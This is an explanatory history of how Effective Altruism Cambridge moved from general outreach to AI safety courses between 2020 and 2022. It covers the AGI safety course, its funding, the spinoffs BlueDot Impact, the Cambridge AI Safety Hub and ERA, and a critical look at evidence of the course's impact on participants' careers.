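# Effective Altruism Cambridge's move from general outreach to AI safety field-building, 2020–2022

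## What was Effective Altruism Cambridge, and how did its work change between 2020 and 2022?

Effective Altruism Cambridge (EA Cambridge) is a local group in Cambridge, England. It is part of effective altruism (EA), a movement whose members try to find the most effective ways to help others and then act on them. Much of the debate within EA is about which problem to work on. Members call the candidate problems "cause areas", and these include global poverty, the suffering of farmed animals, and the danger that advanced artificial intelligence might do enormous harm.

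Hardly anyone can work on all of these problems at once, so a group that wants to bring people into EA can teach either how to compare ways of doing good or one particular problem. In the two years after November 2020, the organisers in Cambridge put increasing effort into teaching particular problems, and their AI safety course became the largest of these efforts.

Longtermism has drawn many people in the movement toward AI. EA Cambridge describes it to newcomers as the belief that making the far future go better is among the most important moral tasks today. On that view, a catastrophe that ended humanity or permanently ruined its prospects would be far worse than its death toll, because it would also prevent the generations that might have followed. Longtermists call such dangers existential risks, and many rank AI near the top. Their main worry is artificial general intelligence (AGI),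 meaning AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people or better. AI safety is the work of preventing serious harm from advanced AI. It includes technical research on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what their makers intend, and governance, which covers laws, standards and institutions.

Many local groups teach EA through an introductory fellowship, which is more like a book club than a job. These fellowships usually run for six to ten weeks, with weekly readings and discussions in groups of three to ten people, according to *Introductory fellowship*, a reference entry on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site. Groups tend to put the fellowship early or midway in their "funnel", the steps from a first meeting to serious involvement. A cause-specific fellowship uses the same format but spends every week on one subject, such as AI or global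 poverty.

### Talks, a fellowship and one reading group

EA Cambridge ran its own introductory fellowship around this time. James Lester, later the group's president, joined through it as a first-year student, probably in 2020 or 2021, according to EA Cambridge's *Our Committee*. In 2020 the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), the movement's central organisation, held hiring rounds to find organisers for New York and Cambridge (presumably the English one), because it thought that paying full-time organisers in key places was one of the best ways to make local groups more effective.

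Neel Nanda (2020), in *Local Group Event Idea*, described a series of talks he had started in Cambridge that autumn. Every other Sunday evening, two members each gave an informal talk over Zoom, and the audience then split into small rooms to discuss it. Speakers were meant to pick a topic they did not already know well, because Nanda thought most of the value came from what they would learn while preparing. By 20 December, six people had spoken, to an average of about eight listeners, and five more talks were scheduled. Five of the six speakers thought the commitment had made them put significantly more effort into their topic.

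Three of the six talks were about existential risk or the far future. One member reviewed the first part of *The Precipice*, Toby Ord's book on existential risk. Another tried to estimate the cost-effectiveness of working on such risks, and Nanda used his own talk to find out whether the case for a career in AI safety convinced him. The other three talks covered the choice between reducing suffering and promoting flourishing, a voting system, and the effect of energy sources on the values of past civilisations. Six talks are a tiny sample, and Nanda invited only people who were already engaged, but the committed members were clearly interested in longtermist problems before anyone in Cambridge had a course on them. Nanda also thought a local group should do much more than recruit, and he wanted it to push its more engaged members to work out their own position on causes and careers.

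The only regular AI safety activity in Cambridge was a discussion group that met to talk about a paper or a blog post. Newcomers tended not to come back.

### Courses on poverty, China and AI

The organisers used the new format for other causes as well as AI. *Cause-specific fellowships*, a planning document circulated among organisers of local groups, lists eleven existing projects, with Dewi Erwan of EA Cambridge named beside three. One was on effective giving and global poverty, one on China and global cooperation, and one, with the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo, on AGI safety. The list does not show which of the three Erwan began first.

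Organisers elsewhere were also trying cause-specific courses. Bella Forristal at EA Oxford had one on wild animal welfare, Sean Richardson at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) had one on animal advocacy, and a Stanford group had one on social science and existential risk. But the format leaned toward AI from early on. Six of the eleven entries in *Cause-specific fellowships* were about AI, and they involved people in Oxford, Stanford, UCLA and Berkeley as well as Cambridge. The writer, who had run such a course, suspected that the format was new and wanted the groups to pool their findings on whether the courses helped the people who attended, whether they created a separate community around each cause, and whether that was a good thing.

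The document has no date, but the best guess is early 2021. It includes Erwan and Ngo's course, an idea that dates from November 2020 at the earliest. A wish list at the end includes nuclear weapons policy, biosecurity and cellular agriculture (growing animal products from cells). By late 2021 EA Cambridge was preparing courses on nuclear security, biosecurity and alternative proteins, so the wish list would have been out of date by then.

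### From November 2020 to early 2022

The AI course grew out of a conversation in November 2020 between Erwan and Ngo about AI safety in Cambridge, particularly the reading group. Ngo offered to put together a curriculum that would take people through the subject in a sensible order. They first tried it with ten leaders of AI safety groups from around the world, who could teach it later. The trial ran for seven weeks between January and March 2021. Five of the leaders did the readings with Ngo and five with Evan Hubinger, another AI safety researcher.

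Ngo then made large revisions, and in late May 2021 EA Cambridge opened applications to everyone. The seminars ran online through July and August, with 168 participants, most of whom lived outside the UK. In a way, this was a bigger change than the new subject, because a local group was now teaching people who would never come to its meetings. Some applicants cared more about policy than about machine learning, so the organisers put together a short governance curriculum, which replaced the last three weeks of readings for the governance cohorts.

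For the third round, from January to March 2022, the organisers planned two full tracks. The alignment track was for people with a background in mathematics or computer science who were considering technical research, and the governance track was for people considering careers in policy. A fuller governance curriculum was in progress, with help from governance researchers and the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative, a sister project in California. EA Cambridge also offered materials and advice to any group that wanted to run its own version, and it planned to help with in-person cohorts in other cities.

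Meanwhile, existential risk in general had got its own organisation, the Cambridge Existential Risks Initiative (CERI). According to a later account by the Existential Risk Alliance, CERI began in April 2021 as a project at the university to raise awareness of existential risk and promote research on it. Its main activity was a summer fellowship in the ordinary sense, in which CERI paid people to do research. Ten fellows took part for eight weeks in 2021. For 2022, CERI advertised a ten-week fellowship from July to September and invited undergraduates as well as others to apply. Students ran some of CERI's other projects on their own, including an introductory course on existential risks.

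By late 2021 EA Cambridge also had courses at various stages of development on alternative proteins (substitutes for meat and other animal products), climate change, biosecurity and nuclear security. The organisers modelled them on the AI course, which they had modelled on the introductory fellowship.

### What the funders paid for

The group's legal entity, Cambridge Effective Altruism CIC, was a community interest company, a British type of company for social purposes. Its grants from this period help show how far it had turned toward AI, because funders had to state what the money was for.

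The first grant came from the EA Infrastructure Fund, a pool of donations for building up the movement. *May-August 2021* (Daniel, Shlegeris and colleagues, 2021) reports that the fund gave EA Cambridge $50,450 to pay the ten summer fellows at CERI. Buck Shlegeris, the fund manager who evaluated the grant, thought the programme had gone well, based on survey data and his rough sense of the fellows. That is thin evidence for a grant that the fund counted among the highlights of the round and that was somewhat larger than its average grant at the time. The fund was growing fast, and Daniel and colleagues expected it to give away more than $5 million in 2021, over 2.7 times its 2020 total.

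A larger grant followed within months. Daniel, Hutchinson and colleagues (2022), in *September-December 2021*, listed $200,000 to "build and grow the EA ecosystem in Cambridge". The money was for office space, for facilitators on several fellowships, and for full-time staff to work on movement-building projects. All of that is general. The reason for the grant was more specific: Shlegeris singled out the AGI safety course as the best example of the group's past work, and he called it very valuable. So the success of the AI course helped the group to raise money for everything else. (It may have helped that most of the fund's managers leaned toward longtermism, as Daniel and colleagues acknowledged when they announced a new manager with an interest in global health and animal welfare.)

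EA Cambridge also did field-building for alternative proteins. Field-building means increasing the number, skill and connections of the people who work on a problem, as distinct from working on it directly. Greig, Beck and colleagues (2022) reported in *March–April 2022* that the Animal Welfare Fund had given EA Cambridge $130,000 for a year of this work. The money covered staff and facilitators for an Alternative Protein Fundamentals Program. The fund's managers saw a reasonable chance that the program would add to the years of research that people spend on alternative proteins, and they liked how open the organisers were about their plans. EA Cambridge had published a retrospective on the similarly structured AI course, and Greig and colleagues expected others to learn from the protein course too, whether or not it worked.

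These three grants total $380,450, and none was for AI safety alone. The largest sum of the period was the $509,543 that Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker with far more money than either fund, recommended for CERI's summer research programme. This was about ten times what the Infrastructure Fund had spent on the previous summer's fellows. According to a later Open Philanthropy grant notice, the recommendation was made in March 2022. It came out of a call for outreach projects to enlarge the community of people who want to improve the long-term future.

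Judging by their funding, EA Cambridge and its offshoot had turned toward several specialised fields, with existential risk in general receiving the most money. This somewhat understates AI's share, because the $200,000 included facilitators' pay and CERI's fellows could work on AI safety. The funding's stated purposes did not show that the AI course was the group's best-known product.

### The separation of 2022

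In the second half of 2022, the people mainly responsible for Effective Altruism Cambridge's AGI Safety and Alternative Protein courses moved them to a new non-profit project, BlueDot Impact. They said they wanted to concentrate solely on the courses. They announced the project late in the year, and in the discussion under the announcement a team member mentioned having thought about alternative names since the summer of 2021. If so, the idea of giving the courses their own identity is about as old as the first open round. BlueDot Impact is now associated with AI safety teaching, but it began with both the AI and protein courses.

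The AGI safety course taught people all over the world, but people in Cambridge still needed somewhere local to go. The Cambridge AI Safety Hub started in September 2022. Erlebach (2023), its only full-time organiser until the summer of 2023, listed what it had done by then: introductory reading groups using the AI Safety Fundamentals curriculum (the later name of the AGI safety course), a programme of supervised group research projects, and two machine learning bootcamps. Two years before the hub started, Cambridge had only one discussion group, with no entry point for beginners. The hub could also draw on the high concentration of AI safety researchers nearby, particularly those in David Krueger's lab.

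Next, CERI's research fellowship moved to a new non-profit project, the Existential Risk Alliance (ERA), which ran it from 2023, while CERI went back to being a student group at the university. ERA's founders wanted to be able to run the programme in other places one day, and they wanted a name that nobody would confuse with the existing SERI, CHERI, BERI or LERI. One commenter thought it a mistake to give up the prestige of the word "Cambridge", though ERA kept it in the title of the 2023 fellowship. CERI continued after losing its main programme, and Good Ventures' *Cambridge Existential Risk Initiative* (2023) records a December 2023 grant toward its expenses as a student group.

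This division of labour was less clear in practice than on paper. Open Philanthropy recommended £21,200 to Cambridge Effective Altruism, not the hub, for Cambridge AI Safety Labs, a programme of several weeks in which experienced supervisors would work with students on AI safety research. The programme sounds much like the hub's own supervised projects and may be the same one. People overlapped too. Olivia Benoit mainly ran CERI but also sat on EA Cambridge's committee, and Robert Harling, once the group's community manager, became director of the Meridian Office, a city-centre workspace that both EA Cambridge and the hub used.

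### EA Cambridge after the split

EA Cambridge continued its general outreach, including the introductory fellowship, with a community manager, a student president and funding from Open Philanthropy. The fellowship round with a deadline of Tuesday 21 January, which must be 2025, was for people not yet familiar with effective altruism. It lasted six weeks, and groups of three to seven met for an hour and a half in central Cambridge. Participants began with the idea that some ways of helping do far more good than others, then spent a week each on global poverty, animals and the long-term future. Week five covered AI and Bayes' rule, which describes how to revise beliefs in light of evidence. The final week was for doubts and counterarguments. People who had finished could go on to a six-week in-depth programme for those who already knew the basic ideas.

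The committee's interests leaned further toward the long term than this curriculum did. Jim Buhler, the community manager after the split, had written his master's thesis on s-risks (risks of suffering on an enormous scale), and Lester was considering a career researching how to protect humanity's long-term future. A later committee was more mixed. EA Cambridge's *What We Do* describes a student group whose members include a full-time organiser and a lead for a global health working group.

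In autumn 2025, EA Cambridge offered a new version of the introductory fellowship, in which students complete the weekly discussions and then do their own research project with a mentor and a chance to win £2,000 (EA Cambridge, 2025). It also offered discussion groups for newcomers and for people interested in a particular cause, career advice, and weekly lightning talks over dinner.

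## Why did the organisers turn to specialised courses?

EA Cambridge does not seem to have published a strategy for these years, so one has to infer the organisers' reasons from Dewi Erwan's retrospective on the summer 2021 AI course, a comment he left on the EA Forum in 2022, and the later recollections of Jamie Bernardi, who ran the Cambridge reading group before he ran the course. Both men had some interest in making the courses look sensible. Erwan was inviting applications for the next round, and Bernardi was offering to consult on course design by the time he wrote his fullest account. But they agree on the main points, and both admit to doubts.

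By their account, the AI course began as a repair to a reading group, and the wider argument for specialised teaching came later.

### A reading group for everyone

Cambridge had one AI safety discussion group, and nobody had made clear whether it required any knowledge of machine learning, so people came both with and without it. Erwan presumed that the newcomers who did not return had felt alienated or out of their depth, though he does not mention having asked them.

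The experienced members got little out of it either. Bernardi recalled that they kept explaining the same basic ideas, and Erwan thought the quality of their evening depended on who else came. Even the regulars had large, random gaps in their knowledge, because the group had never covered the subject systematically. Bernardi later turned this into a rule for other organisers: "A space for everyone is a space for no-one." He advised them to label beginners' events as introductory, or to state what people should already be able to do, such as program a neural network with a standard library.

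Bernardi remembered the course's original aim as modest, to prepare people for the reading group. (His memory is not perfect. He also recalled that the pandemic arrived as Erwan was preparing a larger course in Cambridge, but Erwan and Richard Ngo did not discuss a curriculum until November 2020, well into the pandemic.) The course outgrew that aim because the reading group's problem also existed outside Cambridge.

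### The missing middle of the pipeline

Erwan said people discovered AI safety through popular books such as *Superintelligence*, EA groups, the rationalist website LessWrong, YouTube videos and friends. He thought there was no easy, systematic way to get from there to the technical problems that researchers were debating in papers and blog posts. An interested person might spend months or years reading blog posts alone, trying to work out who was doing what and how any of it would reduce the risk.

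Erwan compared this to a physicist telling people that quantum physics is wonderful and that they should contribute to it, in a world with no undergraduate or postgraduate physics courses. The comparison explains the gap well but overstates the remedy. A physics degree takes years and teaches people to do physics, whereas the AI course gave a good overview of the field in seven weeks, with about two hours of reading and an hour and a half of discussion each week. Bernardi acknowledged that machine learning takes weeks or months of full-time study, and that an undergraduate who lacked the skills at the start of the course would still lack them at the end.

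Bernardi (2023), in *Jamie Bernardi*, a piece for his old college's magazine, wrote that it had taken him four years to reach the front of the AI safety field and that people badly needed a faster way in. In 2020, according to Bernardi, beginners usually got two pieces of advice. One was to read everything on the Alignment Forum, a website for alignment research, where an amateur could not easily tell an important post from a half-baked one. The other was to talk to researchers, which took up the researchers' time and favoured people confident enough to ask a stranger basic questions.

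A theory of change can be pieced together from what Erwan wrote, though nobody at EA Cambridge seems to have drawn one up formally. First, books, videos and EA groups make people curious about AI risk. An expert then chooses the best readings and arranges them so that each builds on the last. Weekly meetings make people do the reading, and a facilitator who knows the field answers their questions. By the end, participants know roughly what the open problems are and where the jobs and grants might be, and they have met other people with the same interest. Some of them then move into AI safety work that they would otherwise have started later or never, so the field grows.

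The meetings mattered as much as the reading list in this plan. EA deliberately looks for neglected problems, and people interested in a problem that few others work on probably have nobody nearby to discuss it with. Erwan also thought that talking to likeable, serious people helped participants to stop seeing AI risk as science fiction. Such conversations may well keep people interested, but they would work just as well if the worry about AI were mistaken.

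Besides growing the field, Erwan hoped the course would help people in EA judge the AI problem for themselves. He suspected that surprisingly few of them understood it in any depth, although the community ranked it among its top priorities. He wanted future rounds to make clear that a career in AI safety would not suit everyone, particularly while jobs were scarce. He thought it plausible that many participants could do more good on other problems, and he did not want them to defer to the EA consensus. These aims conflicted somewhat with the course's content, which mainly introduced the arguments for working on AI safety. Erwan noticed this and wondered whether a separate programme should weigh the arguments for and against.

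He was also unsure how many people to teach. The organisers could teach a large number, perhaps a thousand or more a year, or concentrate on the applicants most likely to contribute to research, if they could identify them.

Erwan did not think the course filled the whole gap. The field also needed support for local AI safety groups, training in machine learning, and a single website that gathered the main readings, funders, organisations and jobs, as the Good Food Institute's site did for alternative proteins. Someone had to work out whether and how to approach established machine learning experts. People who had finished a course needed help to start real technical projects, and ways to find out whether they were better suited to research, engineering or theory. Erwan thought much of this could be done without taking up a lot of researchers' time. The Cambridge AI Safety Hub later took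 on some of it locally.

### Interest without an outlet

When Erwan opened the course to the public in 2021, he expected about 50 applications and got more than 250. He thought lockdowns might explain part of this, since people worldwide were stuck at home looking for things to do online. Bernardi put more weight on the years EA had spent telling people that AI safety was important and that too few people worked on it, while giving them little to do about it. He called the result an "interest overhang", meaning more interest in a field than its teaching could absorb. He advised others to check for one, with a talk or a sign-up form, before they spent time on a curriculum.

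On this account, the specialised course depended on general outreach. Bernardi did not think courses created much interest by themselves. Most people who took this one had already read a book or a few blog posts about AI safety, and he recommended that a field nobody has heard of start with advocacy instead.

He also argued that a young field takes shape when people think about a problem within broadly the same framework, and that a curriculum's shared readings give them one. They can then argue without explaining everything from scratch. Critics benefit too, because they can see the existing ideas and what is missing. The course designers often found no clear written explanation of a concept they wanted to teach, and so learned what someone ought to write next.

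This gives whoever chooses the readings a lot of influence. Bernardi accepted that a curriculum reflects its designers' view of the field, and he thought this was fine because anyone who disagreed could criticise it or write another. One commenter on his account was tempted to write another, partly because the latest version of the course had dropped agent foundations, the theoretical study of what goal-directed systems are. But designing a rival course is a lot of work, and most beginners will take the one that already exists.

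### Two early objections

Some people in AI safety did not want the course because they thought serious people could teach themselves. Many of those already in the field had done so, because there had been no other way in, and they suspected that the available material was good enough for anyone determined. Bernardi conceded that someone willing to work through the sources alone would plausibly make a successful researcher, and that it made little sense to put many people through a course when there were few places for them to go afterwards.

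He still thought the course was worth running, because even very able people lose time designing their own curriculum, and they usually have other good uses for that time. They may also never find the most important ideas if they only trawl through forums. These replies are good because they apply to the very self-starters the objectors had in mind. Bernardi himself is an example, although his four years presumably included two as a machine learning engineer, which would have taught him things no reading course could.

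Bernardi's other replies are less convincing. He said that a field needs large numbers of people at some point, but he had just admitted that there were few places for them to go. He also said that outsiders feel permitted to contribute once they see the existing work laid out. That is probably true, but the difficulty of the old route may have usefully tested persistence. A course makes that test easier, and he did not say what should replace it.

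The second objection was that a course on AGI safety would advertise AGI. Some participants might find such a powerful technology exciting and set out to build it before anyone knew how to make it safe. Bernardi thought this worry was reasonable at the time, when few people had considered that AGI might be within reach. He answered that most applicants had expressed a genuine interest in safety, and that once ChatGPT was out, everyone was hearing about AGI anyway, so the course could add only a little to the attention.

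Neither answer settles the matter. Applicants to a safety course have a reason to say that they care about safety. Erwan thought they might exaggerate, so he used the feedback form to ask participants how likely they had been to pursue an AI safety career before the course. Someone who does care about safety can still end up helping to build AGI. Erwan counted it as a success that participants had gone on to work at machine learning labs, but he did not say what they did there. ChatGPT's release is a fair defence of later rounds, but it came at the end of November 2022, nearly two years after the first trial of the course, so it cannot have been a reason to run the early ones.

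Bernardi's own account contains a better answer. If most participants had already read about AI safety before they applied, they did not first hear of AGI from the course. That makes the risk smaller, though learning more about AGI could still lead someone to work on building it. Bernardi admitted that he and his colleagues never satisfied all the critics, but they went ahead because they thought making the field more accessible was worth it.

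### From a course to cause-focused communities

By late 2021 the organisers were copying the format for other causes, and Erwan soon made a more general argument for doing so in reply to a blog post. In *Before There Was Effective Altruism, There Was Effective Philanthropy*, the pseudonymous blogger Cold Button Issues complained that EA had become a set of beliefs that people had to accept or reject as a whole. The blogger argued that someone who hears that AI might wipe out humanity will ask how to stop it, and doesn't need to be told about the vast number of descendants who might one day live in space. The blogger wanted funders to pay for groups devoted to particular problems, with names like "Engineers Against Extinction", and not to treat every member as a future effective altruist.

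Erwan agreed with much of this in a comment included in *All of DE's Comments + Replies* (DE is his account name). He was often frustrated that EA outreach began with moral beliefs that people did not need in order to choose a high-impact career. He thought engineers and entrepreneurs were less likely to enjoy philosophising, so this approach could put off the people that some causes needed most, though he gave no figures. He added that his organisation already focused on building communities around causes more than other groups did, and that it had full-time staff for different causes. He did not name the organisation, but the causes he listed match EA Cambridge's courses.

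He acknowledged that a lighter approach to philosophy could go wrong in three situations. Some people may need to reconsider their long-term goal throughout their careers, which they cannot do well without thinking about what they ultimately value. Shared moral beliefs may also help members of a community cooperate. And in some fields a well-meant project can do serious harm, so it helps if people take the whole range of possible outcomes seriously before they act. He therefore wanted student organisers to keep the philosophy, but to attract people with a message that suited them and see later who wanted to think hard about doing the most good.

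AI safety fits at least two of these exceptions rather well. Its researchers disagree about what would help, and the second objection to the course was that well-meaning people might make things worse. So the argument is weakest for the group's largest course, even though that course was looking for the sort of technical people whom philosophy might put off. According to the forum's *History of philanthropy* page, the blog post appeared on 26 June 2022, so the reply came more than a year after the AI course opened to the public. The reply is therefore better evidence of how Erwan later saw the work than of why he began it.

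Bernardi had a more personal reason for preferring specialised groups. Commenting as jamie b on Hawking's *Bad omens in current community building* (2022), a critique of EA student groups, he wrote that people often told him EA looked like a cult, and that membership could seem all or nothing. He thought a group built around one problem required a more manageable commitment, and that people could join without making it part of their identity. He still supported EA Cambridge and thought EA motivations were important.

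A later organiser at EA Cambridge was still weighing a programme built on EA principles against one built on causes in *Four goals for EA community building*, an undated draft. The organiser admitted that principles could seem boring compared with AI safety, but thought that groups based on them could help people set priorities within a cause and start work on strange new ones. Specialising has a drawback here, because someone who joins an AI safety group will probably learn a lot about AI safety but is less likely to hear about a neglected problem that has no group yet.

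### Why the courses needed their own organisation

The founders of BlueDot Impact left EA Cambridge to concentrate on the courses. They announced the organisation as a way to teach people who had useful skills and wanted to work on important problems, but needed support to change career. Erwan had described the same gap in the pipeline a year earlier. The founders had spent the previous months on work that a busy local group had found hard to do well, including improving discussion sessions and listing opportunities for people who had finished a course. They were also building a team that could run the courses for years. Erwan had run the summer 2021 round without a proper team, and he blamed that for many of its mistakes.

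Bernardi put more emphasis on demand. He had meant to continue his own AI safety research while running the course, but as more people applied, the course took up his time instead. The founders responded to this demand by setting up BlueDot Impact with a seed grant from a philanthropic foundation.

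## How did the AI safety course work, and what did it achieve?

The first open round of the AI course, in summer 2021, followed the basic design of the introductory fellowship. The organisers also sorted participants by expertise, which matters more in a technical subject, and offered an optional project at the end.

### How the course ran

To avoid the old reading group's mixture of beginners and experts, EA Cambridge ranked participants and facilitators by how much they seemed to know about AI safety and machine learning and by how far along they were in their careers. The organisers then divided them into groups of fifteen participants and three facilitators with similar rankings. Everyone in a group entered their free hours in an online form, and a program by Thomas Woodside searched for three weekly times that would each suit five participants and a facilitator.

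Richard Ngo opened the course in mid-July with a talk on machine learning for people who knew little about it. The cohorts then held their seven weekly discussions on Zoom. Participants reported spending 4.8 hours a week on average, over an hour more than the readings and discussions were meant to take. The course also included five talks by researchers, two socials, and a Slack channel that paired people at random for one-to-one conversations. After the seventh week, participants could spend about ten hours over four weeks on a project of their own.

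The curriculum Ngo published for the next round, in early 2022, moved from the problem to proposed solutions. It began with what AGI might be and when it might arrive, then covered how a system trained by rewards could end up with the wrong goals and how that could lead to catastrophe. The middle weeks were about training AI on human judgement, including ways to handle tasks that are too hard for people to check by splitting them into parts they can check. The last two weeks covered other research (such as attempts to work out what happens inside a neural network) and AI governance.

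By the organisers' rough categories, 11 of the 28 facilitators were at the level of a computer science undergraduate, 13 had machine learning skills but no PhD, three had a PhD in the field and one was a professional. The 15 who returned a feedback form had, on average, read about two-thirds of the core readings before the course began. So for many groups the expertise must have come mainly from Ngo's choice of readings. Relying on the readings probably made the course easier to expand later, because good facilitators were easier to find than AI safety researchers.

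### Who came, and what went wrong

EA Cambridge admitted 168 applicants, nearly two-thirds of the total, which it gives as 268 in one place and 258 in another. About 120 attended at least three-quarters of the discussions, which seems good for an online course in the middle of summer. By mid-November, 83 had filled in the feedback form.

The median age of those who answered was 24, the youngest was 16, and 70% were white. They were 82% male and 18% female, a wider gap than the 71% to 27% in a 2019 survey of the EA community. One participant said the talks made it clear how few women worked in AI safety.

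Dewi Erwan listed his mistakes at length. The application form asked vague, open questions, and he thought the organisers had probably rejected some good candidates for giving short answers. The scheduling website showed people in India only one hour of the day. A few cohorts lost all their participants while others thrived, and he thought he should have moved people out of the failing ones sooner. He didn't explain the projects properly until around week six, and a talk on how research can lead to impact came when participants had nearly finished them. Only about ten people came to each social, although many participants later named the connections they had made as a major benefit.

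### What participants thought

On average, respondents rated their facilitators 8.4 out of 10, the discussions 7.8, the readings 7.5 and the exercises 5.7. Many skipped the exercises because facilitators never brought them up. The projects got 6.6, but most of the low scores came from people who had not finished one. Many respondents valued the weekly meetings for making them do the reading.

Respondents also overwhelmingly thought the course had been two to ten times as valuable as what they would otherwise have done with the time. This is hard to interpret because the alternatives varied so much. One respondent would have had a bit more free time over the summer, and would probably have done most of the same readings months or years later.

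Some participants found the readings too philosophical and wanted more about present-day machine learning. Many finished the course still confused about two central ideas, outer alignment (giving an AI the right objective in training) and inner alignment (making sure the AI actually adopts it). The organisers did not test what people had learned, though Erwan was considering adding a survey that would.

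The course also made many people more worried about AI risk. Of those who answered, 42% were more concerned than before, 5% were less concerned, 49% had not changed and 4% were unsure. The roughly eight-to-one ratio of more to less concerned is less impressive because the course did not weigh both sides. Some of the more worried had learned how many different things could go wrong, or how few people were working on them. The less worried generally felt they understood the subject better, and they had noticed how much researchers disagree.

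This one-sidedness also bothered people in a later round. In *Thread*, an EA Forum discussion, Clifford asked people who had taken the course for their reflections. One had hoped for more on whether AI is an existential risk at all, found little, and did not change their mind much. Another wanted more counterarguments and thought some of the technical weeks were of little use to someone trying to assess the risk. A third worried that some of the approaches looked outdated. All three were still positive about the course overall. Another participant had become much more motivated to work on AI, but found it hard to separate the course's effect from that of recent events.

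### The career figure

The most important number in EA Cambridge's evaluation is a 10% average rise in participants' likelihood of pursuing a career in AI safety. Only the appendix makes clear that this means percentage points. Respondents put their likelihood at 57.5% before the course and 68.0% after it, a rise of 10.5 points (18% in relative terms).

Chance is unlikely to explain the rise. Even if people's "before" and "after" answers were unrelated, the spread of the answers would give a standard error of about 3.7 points, and the rise is nearly three times that. The bigger problems are who answered and how the question was asked.

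Of the 168 people admitted, 83 replied. If the other 85 did not change at all, the average rise across everyone admitted is 83 × 10.5 ÷ 168, or about 5 points. Taken literally, that is equivalent to eight or nine extra people going into AI safety. But the people who did not reply may have changed too. Those who lost interest and dropped out were probably less likely to reply, and if non-respondents became about 10 points less likely on average to pursue the career, the whole rise disappears. Some people who loved the course may also not have replied, in which case 5 points is too low.

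Erwan asked for both likelihoods after the course to guard against exaggeration, but this introduces another bias. People who have just spent more than thirty hours on a course may remember being less keen at the start than they were, especially if they know the organiser will read their answers. It would have been better to ask both before and after the course and compare the answers.

There was also no comparison group. The respondents already thought they were more likely than not to work in AI safety, and some would probably have become keener over the summer anyway. The organisers could have asked the same questions of the 90 or 100 applicants they rejected, though the comparison would have been imperfect because they had tried to pick the most suitable people.

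The 15 facilitators who replied thought that, on average, 1.5 people in their cohort were at least 80% likely to pursue a career in AI safety. There were about 33 cohorts, since five of the 28 facilitators had two, so the estimate would imply around 50 such people if the other facilitators agreed. But many of those 50 could have been heading for the field before they applied.

### Counting alumni two years later

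BlueDot Impact's *2022 AI alignment course impact* is a much better study of the next round. It covers the 342 people the organisers accepted in early 2022, out of 450 applicants. The round cost £440 per student. BlueDot judged from the applications that 18 of the 342 were already working on AI safety. In 2024 it surveyed the alumni, searched for them on LinkedIn and elsewhere online, and found 123 working on AI safety more or less full-time, which is 36% of the 342 (BlueDot gives 37%).

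BlueDot tried to estimate what would have happened without the course. Of the 105 newcomers to the field, 85 had already written in their applications that they wanted to work in it. BlueDot claims to have helped them find good roles sooner and do better in them, but doesn't claim to have brought them into the field. The other 20 had either planned a different career or had no plan. BlueDot believes that "most of the 20" would not be working on AI safety without the course, but in the study's conclusion it makes this claim about all 20.

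If all 20 do count, the course changed the careers of about 6% of the people it admitted, at a cost of roughly £7,500 for each of them. (This is close to the 5 points from 2021, but the two estimates rest on such different assumptions that they hardly confirm each other.)

The study improves on the 2021 survey because it counts jobs instead of intentions, can include people who never answer surveys, and uses plans that people wrote down two years earlier. But the figure of 20 could easily be too high. ChatGPT came out less than a year after the round began, and interest in AI safety and the number of jobs grew. Someone with no career plan who was curious enough to apply for an alignment course might well have found another way into the field. The figure could also be too low, because some of the 85 may have had plans they would never have carried out alone.

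BlueDot could have narrowed this down by looking up the 108 people it had turned away. It also had no reliable attendance records for 2022, so it could not check whether people who came every week did better than people who hardly came.

### Growth after 2022

The organisations that grew out of EA Cambridge are now much larger than it was. According to BlueDot Impact's *About us*, by late 2026 over 10,000 people had taken its courses. It had raised $71 million and awarded $12.6 million in grants to people changing careers or starting projects. It had 20 staff, mostly in San Francisco and London, and planned to have 50 within a year. Its free courses cover AI safety, AI governance and biosecurity, but no longer cover alternative proteins, one of the two subjects it began with.

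The Cambridge AI Safety Hub is much smaller. It had two full-time staff in early 2025, when it advertised for a third in *CAISH Full-Time Leadership*. Open Philanthropy has granted it £164,884. The hub runs introductory courses, a six-week "Fast-Track" programme, paper discussions with guest researchers, and a research programme called MARS, which pairs students and early-career researchers with experienced mentors.

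MARS provides much of what participants in the 2021 course had found missing from their projects: more time, collaborators and expert help. In 2025 it began with a week in Cambridge and continued remotely until late September, for eight to fifteen or more hours a week. According to the Cambridge AI Safety Hub, earlier participants had published at leading machine learning conferences, including NeurIPS and ICML. For summer 2026 the Hub offered more than 20 projects and moved the opening week to Oxford.

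The Existential Risk Alliance (ERA), which took over the research fellowship, has narrowed its focus as it has grown. In 2023 ERA still supported research on biosecurity, climate change and nuclear risk as well as AI, and it expected to have supported over 60 fellows by the end of that summer. In January 2023 Open Philanthropy had recommended a grant of £661,720 for students researching how to reduce existential risks. Open Philanthropy's *Existential Risk Alliance Cambridge AI Fellowship* records a later grant for a fellowship on risks from advanced AI.

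By September 2025, *Join the Team* described ERA's mission as reducing risks from frontier AI, meaning the most capable systems of the day. Biosecurity remained part of the mission only where it overlapped with AI. The fellowship ERA has planned for January to March 2027 has three tracks: AI governance, technical AI safety, and technical work that supports governance. ERA thinks the next two or three years could be critical for reducing the risks from frontier AI, and that few organisations are working on these risks.

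### What the larger programmes can show

BlueDot Impact now advertises that 25% of its graduates land "impactful roles" within six months of finishing a course. A quarter of its 10,000 alumni would be 2,500 people, but BlueDot says on the same page that only a few thousand people are working to make AI go well. The 25% probably includes jobs outside AI safety or comes from a smaller group of graduates, although BlueDot may have supplied a huge share of the field.

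BlueDot was more cautious in 2024. BlueDot Impact's *Getting good people retrospective (AI Alignment March 2024)* looked at which participants had done high-quality projects, which had been picked out as promising by facilitators, and which had missed at most one session. Staff warned that such measures were probably "highly lossy proxies for impact". For the next round, they concentrated on improving the course because its impact was so hard to measure directly, according to BlueDot Impact's *AI Alignment June 2024 course retrospective*.

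ERA's *Alumni outcomes* includes twelve testimonials and names 27 former fellows who work on AI risk, out of more than 200 people ERA has supported. One 2023 fellow thought it highly likely that they would not have their current job without the fellowship. These testimonials are some evidence, but ERA chose them, and it does not publish how many of its fellows went on to work on AI risk.

In *Do AI safety talent programmes work* (2026), Laura Thomas-Walters audited 17 programmes, including BlueDot, MARS and ERA. None had published a comparison of its participants with rejected applicants or any other group. She criticised BlueDot's 25% figure in particular, because it came with no definition of an impactful role, no denominator and no method. She also pointed out that placing someone in a job enlarges the field only if nobody equally good would otherwise have filled it. BlueDot's study of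 the 2022 round did not address this.

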